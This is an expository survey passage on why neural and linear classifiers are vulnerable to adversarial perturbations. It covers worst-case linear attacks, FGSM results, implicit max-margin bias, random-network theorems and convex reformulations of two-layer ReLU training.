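Suppose a linear classifier has the score $w\cdot x+b$, the input $x$ has the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and the attacker may change each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$. A change $r$ moves the score by $w\cdot r$. The most damaging choice moves every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$, in the direction that pushes the score away from the correct sign:

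$$r_j=-y\,\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w_j),\qquad y\,(w\cdot r)=-\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|=-\epsilon\,\|w\|_1 .$$

No other change within the budget does more, because coordinate $j$ can contribute at most $\epsilon|w_j|$. The label flips once $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ exceeds $y(w\cdot x+b)$.

A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has $d=10{,}000$ coordinates. If every weight has size 0.01, the Euclidean length of $w$ is $\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.01^2}=1$, and the absolute weights sum to 100. A point at Euclidean distance 1 from the decision boundary then has a score of 1 or $-1$. Suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, one hundredth of the brightness range, in the direction that moves the score toward 0. The score changes by $0.01\times100=1$, which puts the point on the boundary, and any larger step flips the label.

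Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If each coordinate moves by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically changes by about $0.01\times0.01\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. The deliberate change alters the score a hundred times as much, so a classifier can withstand a lot of noise and still be easy to attack. Training on noise is a poor defence for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues used random noise of the attack's size to train two maxout networks, whose hidden units output the largest of several weighted sums. The networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked digits.

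A linear classifier can be robust even in high dimension, because evidence for the correct label can also add up across coordinates. If every coordinate of a point were shifted by 0.5 towards the correct class, its score would be $0.5\times100=50$, and an attacker would have to move every pixel by 0.5 to reach the boundary. The point in the example is easy to attack because it is only 1 unit from the boundary, and a change of 0.01 per pixel is enough to cover that distance. Only measurements can show whether real images are this close to the boundary.

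### Attacks on linear and radial-basis classifiers

Goodfellow and colleagues measured this effect on MNIST digits. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes the input by $\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\ell)$, a single step that raises the loss. For logistic regression, this is exactly the worst-case change derived above. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ per pixel, the attack raised the error rate of a logistic regression model trained to tell threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%. Softmax regression, the convex extension of logistic regression to many classes, misclassified 99.9% of attacked digits in the ten-class task, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

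A budget of 0.25 is large, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them easily. At the same budget, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Softmax regression's convex training loss therefore gave it no protection. The network wasn't necessarily more robust than softmax regression, though, because FGSM only approximates the worst case for a network, and a stronger attack might have fooled it more often.

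The two kinds of model also made similar mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a softmax regression model on adversarial examples made for a maxout network. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. If the network's errors came from the particular local minimum it reached in training, softmax regression, which has no bad local minima, would be unlikely to share them.

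The shallow radial-basis network was less fragile under the same attack, with an error rate of 55.4%. Its average confidence was 60.6% on clean digits and only 1.2% on the attacked digits it got wrong, because an attack moves the input away from the centre $\mu$ of each unit. Goodfellow and colleagues credited the units' non-linearity for the difference, but Nar and colleagues dispute this inference because the training procedures also differ.

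Convexity does not explain the difference between these two shallow models either. In one dimension, the loss of a radial-basis unit on a positive example at $x$ is $\beta(x-\mu)^2$, where $\mu$ is the centre and $\beta$ sets how narrow the response is. For $x=0$, the loss is zero at $(\beta,\mu)=(2,0)$ and at $(0,2)$, but 1 at their midpoint $(1,1)$. It is therefore non-convex if training adjusts both the centre and the width, yet softmax regression, whose loss is convex, was the more fragile model. Goodfellow and colleagues say, however, that radial-basis units cannot generalise very well.

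A linear classifier might be fragile simply because no linear classifier can do better on the data. Even training against attacks is a convex problem for logistic regression. Substituting the worst-case change into the loss gives

$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\!\left(1+e^{\,\epsilon\|w\|_1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right),$$

and a solver can find its global minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is of limited use, because a linear function cannot be constant around each training point and still give different points different outputs. A network with a hidden layer can. Their results show that fragility can occur without non-convexity, but a sharper test needs a convex problem in which a robust solution exists and training misses it.

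### Fragile solutions of convex problems

Training data are linearly separable if some $w$ gives every example a score with the correct sign, that is, $y_i\,w\cdot x_i>0$ for all $i$. Usually many directions of $w$ do this, and the logistic loss approaches zero along each of them. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which direction gradient descent takes when the classifier has no separate bias term $b$. The length of $w$ grows without limit, but its direction converges:

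$$\frac{w(t)}{\|w(t)\|_2}\to\frac{w^*}{\|w^*\|_2},\qquad w^*=\arg\min_w\|w\|_2^2\;\text{ subject to }\;y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge1\text{ for all }i .$$

The limit $w^*$ is the solution of a support vector machine. Among all separating boundaries through the origin, the one defined by $w^*$ has the greatest Euclidean distance to the nearest training point.

This happens because, in the gradient, each example pulls $w$ in the direction $y_ix_i$ with strength $1/(1+e^{y_i w\cdot x_i})$. As $w$ grows, this strength falls exponentially with the score, so the examples closest to the boundary dominate the gradient. Soudry and colleagues also show that the direction converges very slowly, only logarithmically in the convergence of the loss, so further training can still improve the margin when the training error is zero and the loss is tiny.

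*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, and shows that the result fails for heavier tails. It also proves that linear networks of any depth converge to the same direction. Extra linear layers make the training loss non-convex, but in this setting they don't change the final classifier or its margins.

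The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the maximum-margin result to explain why such classifiers do well on new data. The result concerns Euclidean distance, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to an attacker whose budget is measured differently, such as by the largest change to any coordinate. Consider one positive example at $x=(1,\,0.01,\dots,0.01)$, with 10,000 small coordinates after the first, and one negative example at $-x$. Gradient descent from zero weights only moves the weight vector $w$ along $x$, so each weight is proportional to the corresponding coordinate of $x$. The score at $x$ is then proportional to $1+10{,}000\times0.01^2=2$, and the sum of the absolute weights is proportional, with the same constant, to $1+10{,}000\times0.01=101$. A change of $2/101\approx0.02$ per coordinate is therefore enough to bring $x$ to the boundary.

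A classifier that used only the first coordinate would withstand changes of up to 1, fifty times as much. Gradient descent selects the fragile classifier because its Euclidean margin is larger, 1.41 compared with 1. Both classifiers fit the data perfectly and the loss is convex, so the bias of gradient descent alone can produce the fragility that the selection reading describes.

#### A trained bias and a poor Euclidean margin

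A classifier with a trained bias can have a poor margin even in Euclidean distance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) mentions the standard way to include a bias in its account of the max-margin theorem, which is to treat the bias as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. Gradient descent then maximises the margin in the enlarged space, where the bias counts towards the length of the weight vector. Nar and colleagues point out that the boundary must pass through the origin of this space, and that the margin in the original space can be much smaller than the largest possible.

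Two points in the plane are enough to show the effect. Let $(11,1)$ be positive and $(9,1)$ negative. They are 2 apart, so the best possible margin is 1, with a vertical boundary halfway between them. That boundary corresponds to $w=(1,0)$ and $b=-10$. Gradient descent instead approaches the direction that minimises $w_1^2+w_2^2+b^2$ subject to

$$11w_1+w_2+b\ge1,\qquad 9w_1+w_2+b\le-1 .$$

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives $w_1\ge1$. The cheapest solution has $w_1=1$, which forces $w_2+b=-10$. The sum of squares $w_2^2+b^2$ is smallest when the two share this total equally, so $w_2=b=-5$. The solution is $w=(1,-5)$ with $b=-5$. Both points then have a score of size 1, and since $w$ has length $\sqrt{26}$, the margin is

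$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{26}}\approx0.20 .$$

The boundary still passes halfway between the two training points, but it is tilted. An attacker can reach it from $(11,1)$ by raising the second coordinate by about 0.19 and lowering the first by about 0.04. The second coordinate is the same for both training points, so it carries no information about the label, yet the classifier is five times as sensitive to it as to the first.

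This happens because the second coordinate and the extra feature for the bias both always equal 1. The gradient is therefore the same for $w_2$ and $b$, and if they start equal, they stay equal throughout training. They have to add up to the offset of $-10$, so each becomes $-5$, and an attacker can exploit $w_2$.

Nar and colleagues' theorem covers any separable dataset in which all points have the same component $\Delta_k$ along each of several perpendicular directions. Let $\gamma$ be the best possible margin and $B$ the trained bias, with the weights scaled so that the smallest difference in $w\cdot x$ between points of opposite classes is 2. The margin from minimising cross-entropy by gradient descent is then at most

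$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\gamma^2+B^2\sum_k\Delta_k^2}} .$$

In the example, $\gamma=1$, $B=-5$ and the only shared component is 1, so the bound equals the actual margin of $1/\sqrt{26}$.

Nar and colleagues infer that a poor margin becomes more likely as the data occupy fewer dimensions, because the sum then has more terms. The formula does not guarantee this, since $B$ also depends on the shared components. If the second coordinate of both points were 10 instead of 1, its size would let training put nearly all of the offset into $w_2\approx-0.99$. The bias would shrink to about $-0.10$ and the margin would rise to 0.71. The damage in this example is greatest when the shared component is about as large as the constant feature. Subtracting the average from the inputs removes the damage, because the two points become $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$.

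Changing the loss also fixes the problem. Nar and colleagues apply the logistic loss to differences between points of opposite classes, which they call differential training. In the example, the difference is $(11,1)-(9,1)=(2,0)$, so gradient descent moves $w$ only along $(1,0)$. Placing the bias halfway between the classes afterwards gives the largest possible margin, 1. This is five times the margin from the original loss, although both losses are convex and the optimiser is the same.

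The theorem applies less directly to deep networks. A network's last layer is a linear classifier acting on the features that the earlier layers compute, so the theorem applies to that layer if those features have few dimensions. In Nar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the features filled only two dimensions after training with momentum, a variant of gradient descent that carries over part of each previous step. After training with Adam or with batch normalisation, which rescales the activity of each layer, 20 of 84 directions held almost all the variance. But an attacker changes pixels, and the earlier layers can magnify a small change in pixels into a large change in features. When Nar and colleagues trained a network with the logistic difference loss, they did not get a large margin in the input until they switched to a squared version of the loss. Their theorem shows that convex training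 can give a poor margin, but it cannot alone explain the fragility of deep networks.

### Networks with random weights

Gradient descent usually starts from random weights, and networks are already easy to perturb at that point. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the model

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x),$$

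where $\psi$ is the activation function, each $a_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the entries of each $w_j$ are independent normal variables with variance $1/d$. The input has length $\sqrt d$. They proved that one gradient step on the input changes the sign of $f$ with high probability. The length of the step stays bounded as $d$ grows, so it becomes tiny next to the input.

The proof uses three facts that each hold with high probability. The output $f(x)$ is at most of constant size, the gradient $\nabla_x f$ is at least of constant size, and the gradient barely changes within any distance much smaller than $\sqrt d$. The network is therefore almost linear in that region, so a constant-sized step against the gradient is enough to change the output's sign, for the same reason as in the linear example.

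A rough calculation gives the size of the step for ReLU units. In a wide network, the output is approximately normal with variance $\tfrac12$, and the gradient has length close to $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$. The distance to the boundary is roughly the size of the output divided by the length of the gradient, and this estimate is below 2 for about 95% of random networks. An input with 10,000 coordinates has length 100 in this model, so a change of about 2% of its length is usually enough. Bubeck and colleagues add that an attacker could use the direction $\sum_j a_jw_j$ for ReLU networks, which doesn't depend on the input, so a single perturbation can work on many inputs.

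These results hold only for certain widths. Daniely and Schacham earlier proved that gradient descent on the input finds adversarial examples in random two-layer ReLU networks, but only when the number of hidden units is a vanishing fraction of the input dimension. For smooth activations, the result of Bubeck and colleagues covers any width that grows more slowly than exponentially in $d$. For ReLU, it covers widths up to roughly $e^{d^{0.24}}$, with a lower limit that grows as a power of $\log d$. At a realistic input dimension of $d=10{,}000$, the upper limit is only about 9,000 units, before any constants in the theorem.

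These limits left open whether extremely wide random networks might be more robust. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, showed that they are not. Their theorem requires the width to grow with the input dimension but sets no upper limit on it, and it covers networks with two or more layers and almost any activation function in practical use. As the dimension grows, the probability that the attack changes the sign approaches 1, while the size of the perturbation relative to the input approaches zero. Montanari and Wu had to show only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient direction, whereas Bubeck and colleagues showed this for the whole region around the input.

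For some activation functions, robustness depends on the scale of the input. Montanari and Wu give the example of units that output zero unless their weighted sum exceeds 1. If the input is much shorter than $\sqrt d$, all the units output zero, and a small change to the input doesn't affect the output.

These weights are untrained, so a bad minimum cannot be what makes the networks sensitive. But the theorems do not describe trained networks. A random network's outputs are unrelated to the correct answers, so a perturbation that flips an output may turn a wrong answer into a right one. Training also changes both the size of the scores and the gradient, and could in principle make the network more robust than it was at the start. Whether gradient descent does this depends on its implicit bias in ReLU networks.

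### Solving a two-layer ReLU network by convex optimisation

A more direct test takes a network that people would normally train by gradient descent and finds the global minimum of its training loss by another route. Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 that this is possible for two-layer ReLU networks. Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, state the result for the penalised training problem

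$$\min_{u_j,\alpha_j}\;\ell\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m}(Xu_j)_+\alpha_j,\;y\Big)+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\|u_j\|_2^2+\alpha_j^2\big).$$

Each row of $X$ is one of the $n$ training examples, $(\cdot)_+$ is the ReLU function, $\ell$ is a loss that is convex in the network's outputs, and $\beta$ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights.

The ReLU step is what makes this problem difficult, but it becomes simple once the set of examples that activate a unit is known. Write that set as a diagonal matrix $D_i$ with a 1 for each example that activates the unit and a 0 for each that does not. Then $(Xu)_+=D_iXu$, which is linear in $u$. Only finitely many patterns $D_1,\dots,D_P$ are possible for a given training set. The convex program gives each pattern two weight vectors, $v_i$ for units that raise the output and $w_i$ for units that lower it:

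$$\min_{v_i,w_i}\;\ell\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{P}D_iX(v_i-w_i),\;y\Big)+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{P}\big(\|v_i\|_2+\|w_i\|_2\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad(2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge0,\quad(2D_i-I)Xw_i\ge0\quad\text{for all }i .$$

The matrix $2D_i-I$ has $+1$ on its diagonal for the active examples and $-1$ for the others, so the constraints ensure that each weight vector produces its pattern. The problem is convex because the loss now acts on a linear function of the variables, the penalty is convex, and the constraints are linear.

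To recover the network, each non-zero $v_i$ becomes a hidden unit with

$$u=\frac{v_i}{\sqrt{\|v_i\|_2}},\qquad\alpha=\sqrt{\|v_i\|_2},$$

and each non-zero $w_i$ becomes a unit with $u=w_i/\sqrt{\|w_i\|_2}$ and $\alpha=-\sqrt{\|w_i\|_2}$. The resulting network is a global minimum of the original problem, as long as the original network has at least as many hidden units as the recovered one. An optimal solution with at most $n+1$ units always exists.

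The one-unit example that showed the training loss to be non-convex illustrates the change of variables. In the convex program, the settings $(\alpha,u)=(2,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,2)$ both become $v=\alpha u=1$, so there is no longer a midpoint between them that could violate convexity. The recovery formula turns $v=1$ into $\alpha=u=1$, which has the smallest penalty of all settings with $\alpha u=1$.

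The exact program is impractical for most data because there are too many patterns. For 40 points in the plane, the upper bound on their number is 11,239. Bai and colleagues therefore solve a smaller program that uses a random sample of the patterns. On a random dataset of that size, 128 patterns gave a consistently low loss, and adding more hardly reduced it.

#### A convex program for adversarial training

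Bai and colleagues also derived a convex version of adversarial training. A perturbation can switch a hidden unit on or off, which would make the chosen pattern wrong. They prevent this with stronger constraints,

$$(2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge\epsilon\|v_i\|_1,\qquad(2D_i-I)Xw_i\ge\epsilon\|w_i\|_1,$$

which keep every unit's pattern the same for all perturbations within the budget. The network is then linear in the region around each training example, and the worst-case formula for linear classifiers applies. For the hinge loss, which charges $\max(0,1-yf(x))$ for a score $f(x)$, the objective becomes

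$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(1-y_k\,x_k\cdot\theta_k+\epsilon\|\theta_k\|_1\big)_+\;+\;\beta\sum_i\big(\|v_i\|_2+\|w_i\|_2\big),$$

where $\theta_k$ is the sum of $v_i-w_i$ over the patterns in which example $k$ is active. The term $\epsilon\|\theta_k\|_1$ is the greatest amount by which an attacker can reduce the score.

The constraints exclude networks whose units switch within the budget, so the program minimises an upper bound on the true adversarial loss. Some of the excluded networks might be more robust than the program's solution.

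### Does the solver or the objective matter more?

Bai and colleagues compared gradient descent with the convex programs under both objectives and measured accuracy for all four combinations. One dataset was 600 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, each shrunk to 147 values. The other was Mammographic Masses, which has five features per case, and they used 581 cases for training. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small FGSM-like steps and brings the perturbation back within the allowed budget after each one. The table gives average accuracy for networks trained with the hinge loss, over seven runs on CIFAR-10 and 20 on Mammographic Masses. For adversarial training by gradient descent, it shows the version that trained on PGD examples.

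| Objective | Solver | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Masses, clean | Masses, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Gradient descent | 79.56% | 45.60% | 81.14% | 52.75% |
| Standard | Convex program | 81.01% | 0.36% | 79.80% | 31.14% |
| Adversarial | Gradient descent | 76.56% | 62.44% | 81.35% | 74.00% |
| Adversarial | Convex program | 78.36% | 66.81% | 80.00% | 75.68% |

The training objective affected accuracy under attack more than the choice between gradient descent and the convex program did. On CIFAR-10, switching from the standard to the adversarial objective raised this accuracy by 17 percentage points with gradient descent and by 66 with the convex program. On Mammographic Masses, the gains were 21 and 45 points. Switching from gradient descent to the convex program raised it by 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 on Mammographic Masses under the adversarial objective,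 but lowered it by 45 and 22 points under the standard objective.

The large drop under the standard objective contradicts the trapping reading, according to which the network with the much lower loss should have been more robust. On CIFAR-10, gradient descent stopped at an average objective value of 0.3146, while the convex program reached 0.0069. The attack fooled the convex program's network on almost every image, although that network was slightly more accurate on clean images than the one trained by gradient descent.

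The convex program used only 36 sampled patterns on CIFAR-10, while Bai and colleagues' sampling guarantee would require 600 or more for this many images, so it may not have found the exact global minimum. This hardly matters for the standard objective. Neither the hinge loss nor the penalty can be negative, so the minimum is at least zero and the network was at most 0.0069 above it.

The most likely explanation is overfitting. The standard objective rewards the correct score at each training point but, apart from a weak penalty on large weights, does not constrain the scores around it. A better solver can exploit this freedom more fully. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, found a related effect on clean data when they trained networks to tell the digits 2 and 8 apart with the squared loss. A high-precision convex solver reduced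 the training loss to 1.1 but reached a test accuracy of only 71%. Ordinary gradient training stopped at a loss of 422 and reached 98.9%. Ten steps of a faster convex method ended at a loss of 223 and also reached 98.9%. Bai and colleagues attribute the 71% result to overfitting. With the cross-entropy loss the gap nearly vanished, at 98.2% compared with 98.9%, so the harm depends on the choice of loss function as well as on how far the solver reduces it.

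The results under the adversarial objective give some support to the robust-training interpretation. On CIFAR-10, the convex program reached an objective value of 0.65, compared with 0.82 for gradient descent with PGD, even though the program minimises only an upper bound. Gradient descent therefore missed a better robust network. On Mammographic Masses, the convex program reached a higher objective value than gradient descent (0.97 compared with 0.70), but its network was slightly more accurate under PGD. It is unclear whether these small gains carry over to adversarial training of deep networks.

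Both datasets are small and have two classes, and the networks had at most 72 hidden units on CIFAR-10 and 240 on Mammographic Masses. PGD can miss adversarial examples, so the accuracies under attack are upper bounds, and the low figure of 0.36% is more certain than the high ones.

Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, removed the need for sampling by replacing ReLU with the quadratic approximation $0.09z^2+0.5z+0.47$. For two-layer networks with this activation, standard training has an exact convex equivalent that needs at most $2(d+1)$ hidden units. They proved that adversarial training with a Euclidean budget also has an exact convex equivalent. Unlike Bai and colleagues' program, theirs has the same optimal value as the original non-convex problem if the network is wide enough.

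They solved both programs on a small breast cancer dataset and attacked the resulting networks with FGSM. At an attack size of 0.9, the network from standard training classified 15% of cases correctly, and the one from adversarial training 76%. The experiment did not include networks trained with gradient descent for comparison, so it cannot show how much the solver matters. But each network was a global minimum of its own training problem, up to the solver's numerical tolerance, so a failure to reach the minimum cannot explain the 61-point difference.

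## Which of many perfect fits gradient descent selects

One explanation for fragility is implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some perfect fits rather than others. Theorists have proved that for two-layer ReLU networks on certain kinds of data, gradient descent approaches a fragile fit even though a robust one exists. A different activation function or different data can lead it to a robust fit instead. Non-convexity plays only a small part in these results, because the algorithm also determines which solution training reaches in convex problems with many solutions.

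### Margins in weight space and in input space

Most of the theorems concern gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size shrinks to zero, on homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $s$ multiplies its output by $s^L$ for some fixed $L$. The two-layer ReLU network with biases,

$$f_\theta(x)=\sum_j\alpha_j\max(0,\;u_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

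is homogeneous with $L=2$. Scaling all its weights by the same positive number changes neither its labels nor its robustness margins, so only the direction of $\theta$ matters.

Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) extended the maximum-margin result for linear classifiers to homogeneous networks. They considered training with the logistic or exponential loss, from the moment when the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example has the correct label. From then on the loss tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to a KKT point of the problem

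$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for all }i .$$

This is the max-margin problem in weight space. Its solution is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

KKT points, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, are the first-order stationary points of a constrained problem, the counterpart of points with zero gradient. At a KKT point every example meets its constraint, and there are multipliers $\lambda_i\ge0$ such that each hidden unit satisfies

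$$u_j=\alpha_j\sum_i\lambda_i y_i s_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad b_j=\alpha_j\sum_i\lambda_i y_i s_{ij}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if example $i$ activates unit $j$, 0 if it does not, and a value between 0 and 1 if the unit is exactly at its threshold. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ is zero unless example $i$ has a score of exactly 1 on the correct side. Each unit's weight vector is therefore a combination of the training examples with the smallest scores.

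For a linear classifier, the shortest $w$ that gives every example a score of at least 1 also puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. In a network, the distance from $x$ to the boundary depends on how quickly the score changes near $x$, which depends on which units respond there. But the length of $\theta$ depends on the weights of all units, wherever they respond.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example in which the two margins diverge. The $i$-th of $d$ training examples has $\sqrt d$ as its $i$-th coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Half of the examples are labeled $+1$ and half $-1$. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per example and $\alpha_j=y_j$, give every example a score of exactly $1$ or $-1$. The table compares them for $d=10{,}000$, where each input has length 100. The third column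 gives the smallest sum of a unit's squared weights that rescaling can achieve without changing the unit's output.

| Inner weights | Bias | Squared weights per unit | Change that flips an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_j/d$ | $-1$ | 2.0 | at least 50 |
| $x_j/d$ | $0$ | 0.02 | at most 2.8 |

In the first network, the negative bias keeps each unit switched off for all examples except its own, and an attacker has to move the input a distance of 50 to switch on another. In the second, every example is exactly at the threshold of all the other units. An attacker can switch on all the units with the opposite label by raising each of 5,000 coordinates by 0.04. Each unit changes the score by only 0.0004, but together they move it from 1 to $-1$. The max-margin problem favours the second network by a factor of 100, although it is much less robust. The second network is not a KKT point, but KKT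 points have the same weakness.

### Nearly perpendicular examples

Vardi and colleagues' main theorem concerns $n$ training examples of length $\sqrt d$, of which at least a fraction $c$ has each label. Let $p$ be the largest value of $|x_i\cdot x_j|$ for two different examples. The theorem requires

$$n\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)},$$

so the examples have to be few or nearly perpendicular. If they are exactly perpendicular, $n$ can be as large as about $d/3$. For random directions the limit is of order $\sqrt d/\log d$, which is only about ten examples in 10,000 dimensions.

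A robust network exists under a weaker condition, that $|x_i\cdot x_j|\le ad$ for some constant $a<1$. It has one hidden unit per example, with

$$u_j=\frac{2x_j}{(1-a)d},\qquad b_j=-\frac{1+a}{1-a},\qquad \alpha_j=y_j .$$

The input to unit $j$ is 1 on its own example and at most $-1$ on every other. A perturbation of length $(1-a)\sqrt d/4$ changes these inputs by at most one half, so no unit switches on or off and the label stays the same. No classifier can do much better, because perpendicular examples of length $\sqrt d$ are only $\sqrt{2d}$ apart.

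At every KKT point, by contrast, a single vector $z=\eta\sum_i y_ix_i$ can flip the network's prediction on every example. Subtracting it from any positive example lowers the score to $-1$ or less, and adding it to any negative example raises the score to at least 1. Its length is at most a constant times $\tfrac1c\sqrt{d/n}$, which is smaller than the robust network's margin by a factor of order $\sqrt n$. For 3,000 perpendicular examples in 10,000 dimensions, half of each label, the constants in the proof give a length of about 9, while the robust network withstands any perturbation of length 25. The theorem holds for any number of hidden units and for any starting weights from which training succeeds.

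The proof starts from the formula for $u_j$. Units that raise the output point towards positive examples and away from negative ones, and units that lower it do the reverse. Because the examples are nearly perpendicular, subtracting $z$ from a positive example reduces the input to every raising unit and increases the input to every lowering unit. Some lowering units may start switched off, so a larger input has no immediate effect. Vardi and colleagues bound how far below the threshold these units can be, and the first part of the perturbation brings them all up to the threshold.

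After that, every further step lowers the score. The units that lower the score must together be strong enough to give the negative examples a score of $-1$, so the rest of the perturbation can reduce the score by 2. A separate argument shows that every example starts with a score of exactly 1 or $-1$, so this reduction flips the label. The sum $\sum_i y_ix_i$ has a length of about $\sqrt{nd}$ and $\eta$ is of order $1/n$, so the perturbation is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The network is slightly sensitive to the direction of every training example, and the attack adds up these sensitivities, much as an attack on a linear classifier adds up small changes to many coordinates.

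The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, and it describes robustness at the training points. An extension allows any number of examples, as long as those with the smallest score satisfy the conditions. Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments well beyond the limit on $n$, training networks with 1,000 hidden units on up to $d^{1.5}$ random points with random labels (about 31,600 points at the largest dimension, 1,000). At least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the smallest, and one vector much shorter than $\sqrt d$ flipped the classification of all of these. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units hardly affected the size of the perturbation.

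These training runs were atypical. To get close to the theoretical limit, Vardi and colleagues kept increasing the learning rate until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$. The labels were also random, so the networks could only memorise them.

### Why a better optimiser would not help

The max-margin problem in weight space is non-convex, and Vardi and colleagues note that its KKT points need not even be local minima. But the theorem covers every KKT point, including the global minimum, so getting stuck at inferior ones does not explain why gradient flow reaches fragile networks.

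This last step needs a condition called a constraint qualification, because a constrained minimum is not always a KKT point. For example, the only solution of "minimise $x$ subject to $x^2\le0$" is $x=0$. The constraint has zero slope there, so no multiplier can balance the slope of the objective.

Homogeneity rules out this problem for the networks considered here. At any minimum, the general first-order conditions (due to Fritz John) guarantee multipliers $\mu\ge0$ and $\lambda_i\ge0$, not all zero, such that

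$$\mu\,\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i y_i\,g_i .$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of $f_\theta(x_i)$ with respect to the weights, or a generalised gradient if a unit is at its threshold. Only examples with $y_if_\theta(x_i)=1$ have a non-zero $\lambda_i$. The minimum is a KKT point if $\mu$ is positive. For a homogeneous network with $L=2$, $\theta\cdot g_i=2f_\theta(x_i)$, so taking the dot product of both sides with $\theta$ gives

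$$\mu\,\|\theta\|^2=2\sum_i\lambda_i .$$

If $\mu$ were zero, every $\lambda_i$ would be zero as well, which contradicts the conditions. So $\mu$ is positive, and the global minimum is a KKT point.

Under the theorem's assumptions, even an optimiser that solved the max-margin problem perfectly would produce a fragile network. This counts against blaming non-convexity, since the best solution is already fragile. The robust network with one unit per example is not a KKT point when the theorem's perturbation is shorter than that network's margin. If gradient flow started from that network, with the weights scaled up enough to make the loss small, it would eventually move away and end at a fragile one.

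### Clustered data and new inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to inputs outside the training set and to much larger training sets. The data form $k$ clusters whose centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular. All points in a cluster share a label and are scattered around its centre with standard deviation $\sigma\le1$ per coordinate. The training set needs at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples, roughly enough to include every cluster, and its size can grow as any power of $d$.

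With high probability, every KKT point then labels nearly all new inputs correctly, but a single perturbation of length at most a constant times $\tfrac1c\sqrt{d/k}$ flips the network's labels on nearly all of them. Here $c$ is now the smaller of the two labels' shares of the clusters. A robust network also exists, with one unit per cluster, inner weights $4\mu_j/d$ for a cluster centred at $\mu_j$, and a bias of $-2$. With high probability, it withstands perturbations of length $\sqrt d/8$. The implicit bias therefore leads to both good accuracy and poor robustness.

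Frei and colleagues explain the trained network's fragility by comparing it with a linear classifier whose weight vector is, up to scale, the signed average of the cluster centres. That classifier is sensitive to changes in the direction of every cluster, so an attacker can combine all $k$ directions. Near a given input, the robust network responds only to one cluster's direction. The trained network could in principle do the same, but its units average over features that the robust network keeps separate, so it remains sensitive to all $k$ directions. When the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, avoids this problem, and an attacker must move an input a distance of order $\sqrt d$ to change its predicted label.

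The theorem's conditions are hard to meet at realistic sizes. With 10,000 input dimensions, exactly perpendicular centres and $\sigma=0.01$, they allow at most 26 clusters. With $\sigma=1$, even two clusters would require about 1.4 million dimensions. The fragility also depends on having many clusters. If $k$ stays fixed as $d$ grows, the bound of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ grows at least as fast as the distance between clusters.

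### Directions that the data never use

Fragility can also come from weights that training leaves unchanged. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studied training data that lie in a subspace with $\ell$ fewer dimensions than the input. The gradient with respect to a unit's inner weights is a combination of training inputs, so gradient descent changes those weights only within the subspace. In the $\ell$ directions orthogonal to the subspace, the weights keep their random starting values. For example, the weights on a pixel that is black in every training image never change.

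The network therefore responds to changes in directions that carry no information about the label. Melamed and colleagues train only the inner weights, starting from a standard random initialisation. For a network with $m$ hidden units, of which $k_x$ are active at an input $x$ in the subspace, they prove that with high probability the part of the input gradient perpendicular to the subspace has length at least

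$$\sqrt{\frac{k_x\,\ell}{2md}} .$$

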